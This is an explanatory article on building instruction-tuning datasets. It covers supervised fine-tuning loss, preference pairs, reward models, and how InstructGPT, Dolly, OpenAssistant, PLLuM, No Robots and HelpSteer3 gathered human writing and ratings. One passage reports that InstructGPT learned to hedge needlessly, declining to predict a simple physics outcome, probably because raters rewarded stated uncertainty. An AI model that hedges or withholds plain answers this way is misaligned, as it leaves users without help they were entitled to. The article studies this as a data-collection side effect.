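# Building instruction-tuning datasets from human ratings and written examples

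## What is an instruction-tuning dataset, and what do people contribute to it?

An instruction-tuning dataset is a collection of requests to a language model, each paired with a good answer or with people's judgements of several answers. Developers use it to train a model that only writes fluent text to do what users ask. People contribute by writing requests, writing answers, and judging a model's answers, though not every dataset uses all three. The public datasets surveyed in NLP News' *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data* include databricks-dolly-15k, which contains requests and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks, and OpenAssistant Conversations, which contains crowd-written messages and about 460,000 ratings of their quality.

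Instruction-tuning data is needed because a pretrained language model has learned only to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from a vast amount of web text. Given a question, it continues the text, sometimes with another question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, while an instruction-tuned model would name Paris.

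*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows the same behaviour in GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model with 175 billion parameters. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. The team's tuned model wrote the story. When asked a question about a piece of code, GPT-3 responded with a list of multiple-choice options, although over repeated tries it did answer about half the time. The team chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, but the second shows that the pretrained model can often do the task, though not reliably. Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and answers, aims to make the model more reliable.

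### Demonstrations

A demonstration is a request paired with a written answer for the model to imitate. Here is an invented one:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | My sourdough starter has smelled of nail polish remover since yesterday. Is it dead? |
| Answer | Almost certainly not. That smell usually means the starter has run out of flour to feed on. Throw away all but a spoonful, feed the rest with equal weights of flour and water twice a day, and it should smell yeasty again within a few days. If you see pink or orange streaks, bin it. |

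Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the training step that uses such records. The model receives the request x. At each position t in the answer it assigns a probability to the token y_t that the writer put there. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is

loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)), summed over all tokens of the answer.

Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.693 + 0.223 + 2.303 = 3.219, and most of it comes from the third token. If training raises that token's probability to 0.4, the loss falls to about 1.83. Pretraining uses the same loss, but Lambert explains that in instruction tuning developers mask the request. Its tokens then add nothing to the sum, so the model learns to produce answers rather than users' questions.

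The sum rewards only the writer's exact tokens, each predicted from the request and the writer's own earlier tokens. An equally good answer in other words gets no credit, and a factual mistake in the demonstration gets as much credit as a correct statement. The loss is therefore only loosely related to what people like. Ouyang and colleagues trained on their demonstrations for sixteen passes. The models were already overfitting after the first pass, as measured by the loss on held-out demonstrations, yet further passes made people like the answers more. The team chose its SFT model using a score based on people's comparisons of answers instead of that loss.

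### Preference pairs and reward models

Comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Someone who could not write a good answer about sourdough may still recognise the better of two. A comparison also shows the model something to avoid, which a demonstration does not.

The stored form of a comparison is a preference pair: two answers to one request, with a label for which is better. For the same invented request, with both answers written by a model, the record might read:

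| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | My sourdough starter has smelled of nail polish remover since yesterday. Is it dead? |
| Answer A | No, it is probably just hungry. Feed it flour and water twice a day and the smell should go. |
| Answer B | Yes. A chemical smell means harmful bacteria have taken over. Throw it out and start again. |
| Ratings | Rater 3: A is better. Rater 8: A is better. Rater 21: B is better. |
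| Label | A preferred |

A rating is one person's judgement. The dataset's builders combine the ratings, here by majority, into a label, which is the value used in training. Rater 21 may have liked the caution of answer B, but the label doesn't include that reason.

A reward model learns from many such labels to give any answer a score, including answers that nobody has rated. Developers usually make one out of a language model, by replacing its last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with a layer that outputs a single number r. To fit that number they need a rule linking scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength s, and item A wins against item B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

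P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores answer A at 1.4 and answer B at 0.4, the gap is 1, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is σ(1) = 0.73. The training loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. If the label is "A preferred", the loss is 0.31. If the label is "B preferred", the loss is 1.31, and training raises r_B and lowers r_A with a much larger adjustment. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.4 and 100.4 also give 0.73, and a score of 1.4 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point by shifting all scores so that their human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

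Two training methods use the ratings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to them, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) motivates DPO by noting that a reliable reward model is difficult to train and that a poor one can badly damage the training that follows. But DPO in its usual form relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula, and wrong labels distort its training too.

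### InstructGPT and the common recipe

With InstructGPT, the models that Ouyang and colleagues made from GPT-3, it became standard to start with demonstrations, then use comparisons, and finish with reinforcement learning. OpenAI later said it had trained ChatGPT by the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

The team hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Because some requests would be sensitive, candidates first took a screening test, which looked at four things:

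- how often they agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to stir strong negative feelings;
- how often they agreed with the researchers when ranking model answers;
- how well they answered a small set of delicate requests, on a scale from 1 to 7;
- for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The cutoffs were soft, at 75% agreement on the first two and 6 out of 7 on the third, and the researchers used their judgement to make the final choice. Most of the people they chose lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, and of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35. The researchers kept the team small so that they could answer questions in a shared chat room and revise the instructions when something was unclear.

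At first, there were too few requests to train on. Customers of the plain GPT-3 had learned to write text for it to continue and seldom sent it instructions, so the contractors wrote the first requests themselves, in three forms. For "plain" prompts, they invented any task they liked, aiming for variety. For "few-shot" prompts, they wrote an instruction and several worked examples, such as tweets labeled with their sentiment. For "user-based" prompts, they followed the uses people had described in their applications for access to OpenAI's service. OpenAI released a first model trained on this material to customers in early 2021, and their requests to it then became the main source. The team removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 requests from any one user, and filtered out personal details.

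| Training data | Requests by contractors | Requests by customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | a written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | nothing |

The roughly 13,000 SFT records took less writing than one might expect, because the team built several records from each few-shot instruction, each with a different selection of the worked examples, and because the answers were short. Half of the answers to contractors' requests were 18 tokens or fewer, about one sentence. The 33,000 requests for the reward model produced far more than 33,000 labels, because a contractor who ranks K answers compares K(K − 1)/2 pairs at once, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The whole set therefore contains roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which contractors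 could record and the team left out of training.

Those pairs are not independent pieces of evidence. In a ranking of nine answers, the eight comparisons between neighbours already fix the other 28. Each answer also turns up in eight different pairs. When the researchers shuffled all pairs into one big pile, the reward model met the same answer again and again in separate updates, and it overfitted within a single pass through the data. They then kept all pairs from one ranking together in one batch and averaged their losses:

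loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

The model stopped overfitting, and its accuracy on unseen comparisons improved markedly. The change also saved computation, because the model processed each of the nine answers once instead of running separately for each of the 36 pairs. Lambert points out that the averaging keeps a request with nine answers from outweighing one with four.

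The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). These percentages alone can't establish how good the labels are, but they do show that not every label records a fact on which any careful person would agree. Most comparisons had only one rater because of cost, so the label in most InstructGPT records is one contractor's opinion.

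Reward models trained on some contractors' labels could still predict the choices of others. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. Raters preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-size GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the models had not merely fitted the tastes of the people who trained them.

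The models also picked up some unwanted habits. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the many factors involved. The researchers suspected that their own instructions were the cause. They had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, so contractors may have rewarded hedging, and the reward model may have passed the habit on. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits how the data was made, since contractors judged answers by rules that OpenAI wrote. They acknowledge that the models reflect their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

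### Datasets converted from older tasks

An earlier and cheaper way to get instruction data was to reuse existing datasets. Researchers in language processing had spent years building datasets for single tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and answering questions about a passage. Adding an instruction before each item turns such a dataset into a set of demonstrations. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) did this with more than 60 datasets, using fixed templates (ten per task, according to NLP News). The resulting model, FLAN, had 137 billion parameters and beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 test datasets when neither model was given worked examples.

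*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 1,616 tasks in 55 languages, with about 5 million items. People contributed mainly to whole tasks rather than individual items. Eighty-eight volunteers and students wrote or adapted a definition for each task, averaging 57 words, and added a few correct and incorrect examples with explanations. One or two other contributors reviewed every submission, typically over four to six rounds. Each definition covered about 3,100 items on average, most of which already had answers from earlier work.

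Two studies compared the approaches directly and got opposite results. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on roughly a million FLAN examples and compared it with their own models on requests from OpenAI's customers. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time. The FLAN model did slightly worse than even the plain SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 demonstrations. Wang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model that beat the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 ROUGE-L points on 119 English tasks it had not seen in training. ROUGE-L measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, so a good answer that is phrased differently can score lower.

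Each model did best on the kind of request it was trained on, under a measure that suited that kind. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The older datasets were of little help with open-ended writing and brainstorming because they favour tasks that a program can mark. A builder who wants a general assistant therefore needs people to supply the requests as much as the answers. Ouyang and colleagues thought that the broadest instruction-following model would train on both types of data.

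### From request to trained model

Recipes have grown since 2022. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that starts with about a million demonstrations, most of them written by other models, and he judges that large machine-written datasets now work best for most tasks. Where people do the writing and rating, the work still runs in much the same order:

1. The builders gather requests, either from users or from writers who invent them, and remove duplicates and personal details.
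2. Writers answer a share of the requests.
3. SFT trains the pretrained model on these demonstrations.
4. The tuned model generates several answers to each of a further set of requests.
5. Raters score, compare or rank those answers.
6. The builders check the ratings and combine those on each item into one label.
7. RLHF or DPO trains the model on the labels.
8. Raters compare the new model's answers with an earlier model's, on requests that played no part in training.

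## Who writes the examples, and how is the work organised?

OpenAI never released the examples that its contractors wrote for InstructGPT, so anyone who wanted human-written data for an open model had to find other writers. Databricks had its own employees write databricks-dolly-15k, which it announced in a post called *Free Dolly* (2023). *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of the same name that unpaid volunteers built on a public website. In Poland, a group of universities and research institutes hired annotators on employment contracts to write for PLLuM, a family of Polish language models funded by the Ministry of Digital Affairs. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) explains how they worked.

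OpenAI's use of paid contractors is harder to study in open data. The open dataset closest to InstructGPT's is No Robots, from Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing models and datasets. The *Dataset Card for No Robots* credits "skilled human annotators" but leaves blank the fields on who they were and how they worked.

| | Dolly 15k | OpenAssistant | PLLuM | No Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
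| Writers | More than 5,000 employees, by the company's count | Over 13,500 volunteers | Over 50 hired annotators | Number not given |
| Size | About 15,000 requests with answers | 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings | 47,295 human-written examples | 10,000 requests with answers |
| Incentive | A contest | Points, levels and leaderboards | A salary | Not given |
| Instructions | Short, with examples | Lists of dos and don'ts for each task | Long, with four weeks' training | Not given |
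| Licence | CC BY-SA 3.0, which permits commercial use | "Fully permissive" | Only 1,278 examples are public | CC BY-NC 4.0, which rules out commercial use |
| Known skew | Mostly men at a technology company | Mostly young men, going by a survey; mostly English and Spanish | Graduates writing formal Polish | English only |

### Employees: Dolly 15k

Databricks had its staff write examples because, for legal reasons, it needed a dataset with no text from OpenAI's models. It had trained the first Dolly model on data that Stanford researchers generated with those models, and OpenAI's terms of service bar customers from using such output to build a competitor. Databricks therefore had to answer "probably not" when people asked whether they could use Dolly commercially.

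The collection ran through March and April 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the company set up a contest among its staff. In Latent Space's interview *Mapping the future of truly Open Models and Training Dolly for $30*, Mike Conover, an engineer who worked on Dolly, said that his team made some Google forms and that the chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, emailed thousands of employees twice a day to urge them to take part. He said this was easier than one would expect because people wanted to be part of the moment.

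Databricks employees wrote requests and answers in eight categories. Databricks took seven from InstructGPT: brainstorming, classification, summarisation, information extraction, generation (writing something new), open question answering from general knowledge, and closed question answering from a supplied passage. The eighth was free-form. Where a category needed a passage, employees pasted one from Wikipedia. They could not use any other website, and Databricks told them not to use generative AI to write the requests or answers.

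Halfway through, Databricks also let employees answer each other's questions. They had to rephrase each question first and choose only those they could reasonably expect to answer correctly. This brings the writer a little closer to the model's position, since someone who writes both the question and the answer can shape the question around an answer they already have.

Databricks deliberately gave employees only a brief description of each task and some sample requests. It wanted a high completion rate and accepted that people might follow the task definitions loosely. This led to some faulty records. According to the change log on its repository page, Databricks later deleted those in which the answer merely repeated the request, and repaired others in which the supplied passage was identical to the answer. Databricks also warns that the data may contain typos and factual errors.

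Difficulty affected what people were willing to write. Conover agreed with his interviewers that summarisation was the hardest task to get good data for. He said he could pick out the people and places in a Wikipedia passage while watching television, but that writing a summary takes thought.

The figure of more than 5,000 authors may count everyone who was asked to write, not just those who did, since it is about the size of the whole company at the time. The dataset card gives only "thousands". If the larger figure is right, authors wrote an average of three records each. Conover said that contributions were uneven, though less so than they would have been on the open internet, because colleagues had a stake in making the data useful.

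In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data*, Ghodsi acknowledged that the workforce, though spread over 40 countries, was mostly male and included very few doctors or musicians. He thought the data could still suit business customers. That seems reasonable for summarising a product document but is less convincing for drug discovery, which Tech Brew lists among the intended uses.

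### Volunteers: OpenAssistant

A volunteer can close the browser at any moment and never come back. Kilcher and colleagues therefore split the work into single steps, so that whatever a volunteer had finished was still usable after they left. The website offered these tasks:

- write an opening request;
- reply as the assistant;
- reply as the user, for example with a follow-up question or a change of direction;
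- label a message for spam, breaches of the guidelines and quality;
- rank several replies to the same message.

People could choose a task or let the site pick one at random, weighted towards whatever the project needed most. They completed more than 625,000 tasks.

The steps produce a conversation tree. Its root is an opening request. Different volunteers answer the request, each answer gets a follow-up from someone playing the user, and so on. Any path down from the root is a valid conversation, which the team calls a thread.

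The sourdough question from earlier shows how a tree grows. The account below uses the settings Kilcher and colleagues published, although they changed these settings during collection.

1. **Lottery.** A volunteer asks whether a starter that smells of nail polish remover is dead. The request joins a pool of waiting requests in the same language. If the pool exceeds 1,000, the site stops asking for new ones in that language. Eventually the site draws the sourdough request at random and opens a tree for it.
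2. **Initial prompt review state.** Three people check the request, because dozens of later tasks may depend on it. If their labels mark it as spam or unsuitable, the tree moves to the aborted low-grade state and drops out of the dataset. This one passes.
3. **Growing state.** Two volunteers each write an answer. Two more, playing the user, each reply to one of the answers. One asks how to tell when the starter has recovered, and the other asks whether it is safe to bake with today. Each follow-up then gets two answers of its own. Three people review every message, and three people rank each set of competing answers.
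4. **End state.** The tree now has 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 messages, which is the target size, so the site hands out no more tasks for it.

A moderator can also halt a tree by hand, and the site halts one automatically if more than 25 people decline to reply to the same message.

This tree took 45 tasks: 9 writing tasks, 27 reviews and 9 rankings. It contains four complete conversations with shared openings, and three pairs of competing answers. Completed trees in the real dataset were close to this size, averaging 8.4 messages. The team also had to merge the three rankings of each pair, which is a label aggregation problem.

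The lottery was necessary because volunteers liked some tasks much more than others, especially writing opening requests. Replying as the assistant took more effort and often some research, so it earned more points, some of which depended on how other volunteers later judged the reply. Even so, 52,159 of the 66,497 trees in the released data were opening requests still waiting in the lottery, and only 10,968 were complete. The data contains 161,443 messages, including 8,576 written by machines, but only 92,365 messages are in completed trees. Kilcher and colleagues recommend using the completed trees for most purposes, including instruction tuning.

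Because strangers wrote the parts of each conversation, the guidelines had to supply a common voice. For those playing the assistant, they included these rules:

- present only information that credible sources support, and tell the user when something is unverified;
- ask for clarification if the request is ambiguous;
- warn about the dangers of acting on advice in fields such as medicine, law and chemistry;
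- when asked for an opinion, give at least two common viewpoints and attribute neither to the assistant;
- keep replies concise, explain technical terms, and do not paste text from elsewhere, including ChatGPT.

People playing the user were to ask about real-life needs, vary their phrasing and politeness, and mix simple questions with ones that have no clear answer. They were not to repeat themselves, try to trick the assistant out of its role, or make requests it could only refuse.

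To encourage longer messages, the team put a progress bar under the box where volunteers typed their answers on the website, but the guidelines told volunteers not to overload the user with information. Kilcher and colleagues do not report which had more effect.

Most of what is known about the volunteers comes from a survey announced on the project's Discord chat server. Of the 270 people who answered, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues note that recruiting this way favoured people who were active on Discord. Respondents made up about 2% of all volunteers, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the volunteers as a whole were probably mostly male too. About 95% of respondents were glad to have contributed, but 41% found the tasks repetitive.

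The dataset also has a more certain skew toward heavy users. A small number of them contributed a large part of it, so their interests and values count for more than those of someone who wrote one request.

The project's data covers 35 languages, but English and Spanish dominate. The project grew out of an English-speaking programming community, and well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning publicised it. Aya, a later volunteer project led by the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made language coverage its main aim and recruited fluent speakers of 65 languages.

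### Hired annotators: PLLuM

The PLLuM team hired over 50 annotators, all graduates. Most had studied linguistics or another humanities subject, and those who wrote the technical examples had degrees in computer science. Because the team could count on its annotators to stay from month to month, it had new ones spend four weeks learning the guidelines and then held weekly meetings to discuss old and new tasks. Experienced colleagues with PhDs, called "super-annotators", reviewed all the examples and sent back comments.

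The guidelines go into far more detail than Databricks or OpenAssistant asked of their writers:

- A request may be informal, but the answer must be in correct, formal Polish unless the task calls for something else.
- Polish often marks the speaker's gender. Answers should avoid revealing one where possible and otherwise use masculine forms, because the Polish word "model" is masculine.
- If someone asks whether coffee is better than tea, the answer should be that it depends on the person.
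- A statement that something is forbidden should cite the regulation and its date.
- A quiz needs at least five questions and an answer key.
- If a letter requires a phone number that the user has not given, the answer should contain a placeholder.

Pęzik and colleagues use email to show why trained writers are needed. In a correct Polish email, the greeting ends with a comma, the next line starts with a lower-case letter, and no comma follows the closing phrase. Many real Polish emails break these rules, so a model trained on a great many of them writes both correct and incorrect versions. Using another language model's output was not a safe alternative, because a Polish email in the style of GPT-4 also broke the rules. It opened with a literal translation of "I hope this email finds you well", which sounds odd in Polish. The team found that fewer than 100 well-written emails were enough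 to teach its models the conventions.

Early on, the team adapted about 6,500 items from three English datasets, swapping in Polish places, people and customs. Many of the originals were simplistic or wrong and took work to correct, but the team still found them useful. Later, annotators held conversations with early versions of the PLLuM models and corrected the models' answers. Those writing about programming could also consult the output of Mixtral, an existing open model, if they checked it thoroughly. Pęzik and colleagues call the 47,295 examples "organic", meaning that people wrote them, but some are machine drafts that a person edited, a practice Databricks had ruled out for Dolly.

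Very little of this work is open to others. The first public release has 1,278 examples, less than 3% of the human-written part.

### Choosing what to ask

In OpenAssistant, the volunteers chose the topics. The lottery controlled how many requests went forward, but it drew from what they had written, and young men interested in AI do not ask about everything a general assistant will be asked about. The dataset was still broad, and an automatic analysis of the English messages found 33 topics, including cooking, music, biology and quantum physics. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that a future project could reduce the bias by using a random Wikipedia page to set the topic of a conversation.

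A more direct method is to set a quota for each category. No Robots has round counts in ten categories: 4,560 generation requests, 1,240 open questions, 1,120 brainstorming requests, 850 chats, 660 rewrites, 420 summaries, 350 coding tasks, 350 classifications, 260 closed questions and 190 extractions. Generation and brainstorming together make up 56.8%, and classification and question answering 18.5%. Ouyang and colleagues had reported about 57% and 18% for requests from OpenAI's customers. Hugging Face states that it modelled the dataset on InstructGPT's, and the figures are so close that it very likely based its quotas on OpenAI's. If so, the mix of tasks in No Robots reflects what OpenAI's early customers asked for, although the dataset contains none of their requests.

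PLLuM's builders wanted something else and got a different mix:

| Category | Share of PLLuM's human-written part | Share of the public sample |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 43% | 6% |
| Generation | 25% | 31% |
| Extraction | 6% | 6% |
| Programming | 6% | 2% |
| Adversarial requests | 3% | 10% |
| Translation | 1% | 5% |

The team began with a small, improvised list of simple tasks and added to it during the project. The list behind the public sample has 12 types, 126 subtypes and 34 topics. Generation has 40 subtypes, including complaints, cover letters, horoscopes and name-day or birthday wishes, so that the writers could not fill a quota of "writing" with short stories. Pęzik and colleagues describe the public sample as representative, in that it covers all the types, and offer it as a guide for other projects. The full corpus is a better guide to the proportions for a dataset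 of similar composition, because knowledge questions are about seven times as common there as in the sample.

Quotas fix the kinds of request but leave the wording to paid or volunteer writers, who have to guess what users will type. Logs of real requests remove this guesswork. OpenAI used its customers' requests, and builders without customers can now use public logs such as LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million conversations between people and 25 language models. But logs are also skewed, because they record only what the users of one service thought worth asking, and people soon stop asking for things that a model does badly. GPT-3's customers, for example, had stopped giving it instructions.

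These projects treat difficulty less systematically. OpenAssistant's guidelines encouraged requests that need specialist knowledge or lateral thinking, and volunteers could rate messages from ordinary to creative on a five-point scale. In principle, a builder could use those ratings to select harder requests. The PLLuM team instead built difficulty into its categories. Its adversarial examples include questions that rest on a false claim, instructions to process a text that the user forgot to paste, texts with no instruction, and messy or ambiguous requests. These are hard because it is easy to write a fluent answer that is wrong. They do not test expert knowledge, and a builder who needed answers on tax law or drug interactions would have to recruit people who know those subjects.

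### What each arrangement gains and loses

These datasets differ largely in how many examples each person writes. Dolly's contributors wrote about three each on average, if 5,000 people really took part. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote about 11 messages each on average, and heavy users wrote far more. PLLuM's annotators produced up to 950 examples each.

Databricks employees wrote about three examples each, so giving them four weeks of training would have made no sense. Databricks could only keep the task simple and clean up afterwards. The PLLuM team could teach its annotators a house style and correct them when they strayed from it, which matters for something as exacting as formal Polish. However, relying on a small team narrows the range of voices. If one of 50 writers has a favourite phrase, it can appear in hundreds of examples, and a reviewer with a similar education may not notice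 it. A quirk of one Databricks employee will affect about three records in 15,000.

Costs are harder to compare. Volunteers draw no wages, but OpenAssistant needed a website, moderators, over 200 contributors to its code repository and donated computing power. It also depended on publicity, since new volunteers arrived in waves after YouTube videos about the project. Employees' hours cost the company money even though they are already on the payroll, and a chief executive who can get three examples from each colleague would probably struggle to get three hundred. Salaried annotators are a large commitment, and much of their first month goes on training. The builder can hire contractors for as long as the work lasts and screen them for the skills it needs, as OpenAI did, but most research groups could not afford to do this on OpenAI's scale.

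No arrangement guarantees expertise. Dolly's writers were thousands of technology workers, with few doctors among them. OpenAssistant let anyone contribute, and asked contributors to check their facts and skip messages they could not judge. PLLuM's specialists worked in language and computing, which suited a project whose main aim was good Polish. A builder that hires contractors can in principle buy whatever expertise it needs, but users of the data can check this only if the builder publishes who wrote it, and they cannot check it for No Robots.

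The people who wrote Dolly and OpenAssistant contributed to datasets that anyone may use commercially. The PLLuM team published only a sample of its dataset, and Hugging Face ruled out commercial use. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, but Databricks and the OpenAssistant team collected their data so that they could release it openly, and a call for volunteers would have been less persuasive without that aim.

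People can also write examples in a chatbot's style. Conover noticed that many Databricks employees wrote the kind of answer they expected from ChatGPT, including a four-paragraph reply on how to build a campfire, even though they were not allowed to use ChatGPT. OpenAssistant's volunteers had to write as a language model without opinions of its own. Pęzik and colleagues regard the chatbot answer as a new register, which human writers have to learn before they can write good examples of it.

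## How are people asked to rate answers, and what sways their ratings?

The form a rater fills in limits what the dataset can record. Suppose someone asks a model whether cooked rice can go in the freezer, and the model gives two answers (both invented here):

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Answer A | Yes. Cool it quickly, ideally within an hour, and freeze it in small portions. Reheat it until it is steaming hot. |
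| Answer B | Yes, and it freezes beautifully! Leave the pot on the counter overnight so that the rice cools completely. Then spoon it into freezer bags, press out the air, flatten the bags so that they stack, and label them with the date. Microwave with a splash of water until steaming hot. |

B is friendlier and has better advice about bags, but leaving the pot out overnight is dangerous. Bacteria that survive cooking can multiply in warm rice and produce a toxin that reheating does not destroy. A rater who spots this might fill in the five usual forms as follows:

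| Form | Entry | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score for each answer, 1 to 5 | A: 4. B: 2 | How good each answer is | The reason, and whether this rater's 4 is another rater's 3 |
| Separate scores for attributes | Correctness: A 5, B 2. Clarity: A 5, B 5. Detail: A 2, B 4 | Where each answer is strong or weak | How much each attribute should count |
| A choice | A | Which is better | By how much, and whether either is any good |
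| A graded choice | A is much better | Which is better, and how strongly the rater feels | The reason, and whether either is any good |
| A full ranking, with an answer C that wrongly claims rice can't be frozen | A, C, B | The order of all three pairs | The size of the gaps |

A rater who misses the danger would probably put B first, and none of these forms would reveal why.

Comparing two answers' scores shows which one a rater prefers, but a single choice between them isn't enough to recover the scores. Scoring also requires people to keep a steady scale in mind, and their scales can differ. One rater may give answers A and B a 4 and a 2, while a stricter rater gives them a 3 and a 1, although both prefer A by the same margin.

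### HelpSteer3-Preference

Large projects often combine several forms. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA describe an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons. Each item has a conversation and two answers to its last message, written by two different models. Three to five people rated every item independently, choosing from these options:

- answer 1 is much better (stored as −3), better (−2) or slightly better (−1);
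- answer 2 is slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3);
- neither answer is valid (−100), for pairs so bad that there is no point in picking a winner.

There is no option for a tie. Raters who thought two answers equally good had to pick the shorter one as slightly better.

Raters also scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and ticked boxes for faults such as missing information. They explained each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words without mentioning the other answer. Then they made the graded choice and justified it in 10 to 50 words. The choice had to match the gap between the two helpfulness scores, which could be 0 or 1 point for "slightly better", 1 or 2 for "better", and at least 2 for "much better".

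Wang and colleagues searched the raters' short justifications for keywords to see what raters said they cared about. They found words about correctness in 49.4%, words about clarity and structure in 49.5%, and words about length or detail in 31.2%. For science items, the share mentioning correctness was 62.4%. These counts miss reasons phrased in other words, and raters may not know what swayed them.

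More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries or regions took part. With three to five ratings per item, that works out at only about 19 to 32 ratings each for the released items. Two companies recruited and managed them, with stricter entry requirements for the specialist pools:

| Part of the dataset | Items | Source of requests | Company | Entry requirement | Combined ratings peak near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
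| General | 18,638 | WildChat-1M | Scale AI | No specialist requirement | −2 and 2 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | WildChat-1M | Scale AI | A relevant degree | −2 and 2 |
| Code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Scale AI | Work experience in software engineering | −2 and 2 |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Translated | Fluency in the language | 0 |

WildChat-1M and ShareGPT are public collections of conversations with chatbots. Raters could check claims with a search engine but could not use language models, because a verdict copied from a chatbot would not be a person's judgement. Both companies took measures to enforce the ban.

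The last column of the table shows that Scale AI's raters mostly expressed firm preferences, while ratings from Translated's raters clustered around a tie. Raters could not enter a tie, so a combined rating of 0 came from people who leaned in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to make stronger judgements, or that the multilingual requests may have been easier, so the two answers differed less. ShareGPT's conversations date from before April 2023, when people may have given chatbots less demanding tasks in other languages.

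The data can't separate these explanations, because Translated's raters judged only the multilingual items and Scale AI's raters judged everything else. The code items offer a partial check, since they also came from ShareGPT but have firm ratings. This makes it less likely that the source of the requests explains everything, but a coding request from 2023 may still have been harder than a request in French. Settling the question would require both companies' raters to judge the same items. Until then, model builders can't assume that "slightly better" means the same thing throughout the dataset.

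### When scores and choices contradict each other

In 2023, Bansal, Dang and Grover, in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked people to score answers from an early instruction-tuned model on a scale from 1 to 7. Separately, they asked people to choose between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. For 500 pairs, they compared the choice with the order implied by the scores:

| | Chose "equal" | Chose answer 1 | Chose answer 2 |
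|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Answer 1 scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer 2 scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two forms matched in 40.6% of cases, so Bansal and colleagues reported that they disagree about 60% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because in 45% of cases one form gave a tie and the other a winner, which is unsurprising when people score on a seven-point scale and often give full marks. The two forms named opposite winners in only 14.2% of cases, but that is about a third of the cases in which both named a winner, so ties don't explain all of the disagreement.

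Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, since the team says different raters gave the scores and the choices. A newer experiment, *PRISM-X* (2026), avoids that problem. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier. On each of four topics, participants talked to four models side by side, without knowing which was which, then both ranked them and scored each from 0 to 100.

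People gave their highest score to the model they ranked first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two orderings, averaged 0.57 between people's scores and their rankings. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, which is six for four models. Ignoring ties, 0.57 means that a person's scores and ranking disagreed on an average of about 1.3 of the six pairs, or roughly one in five, even though the same person judged the same conversations in one sitting.

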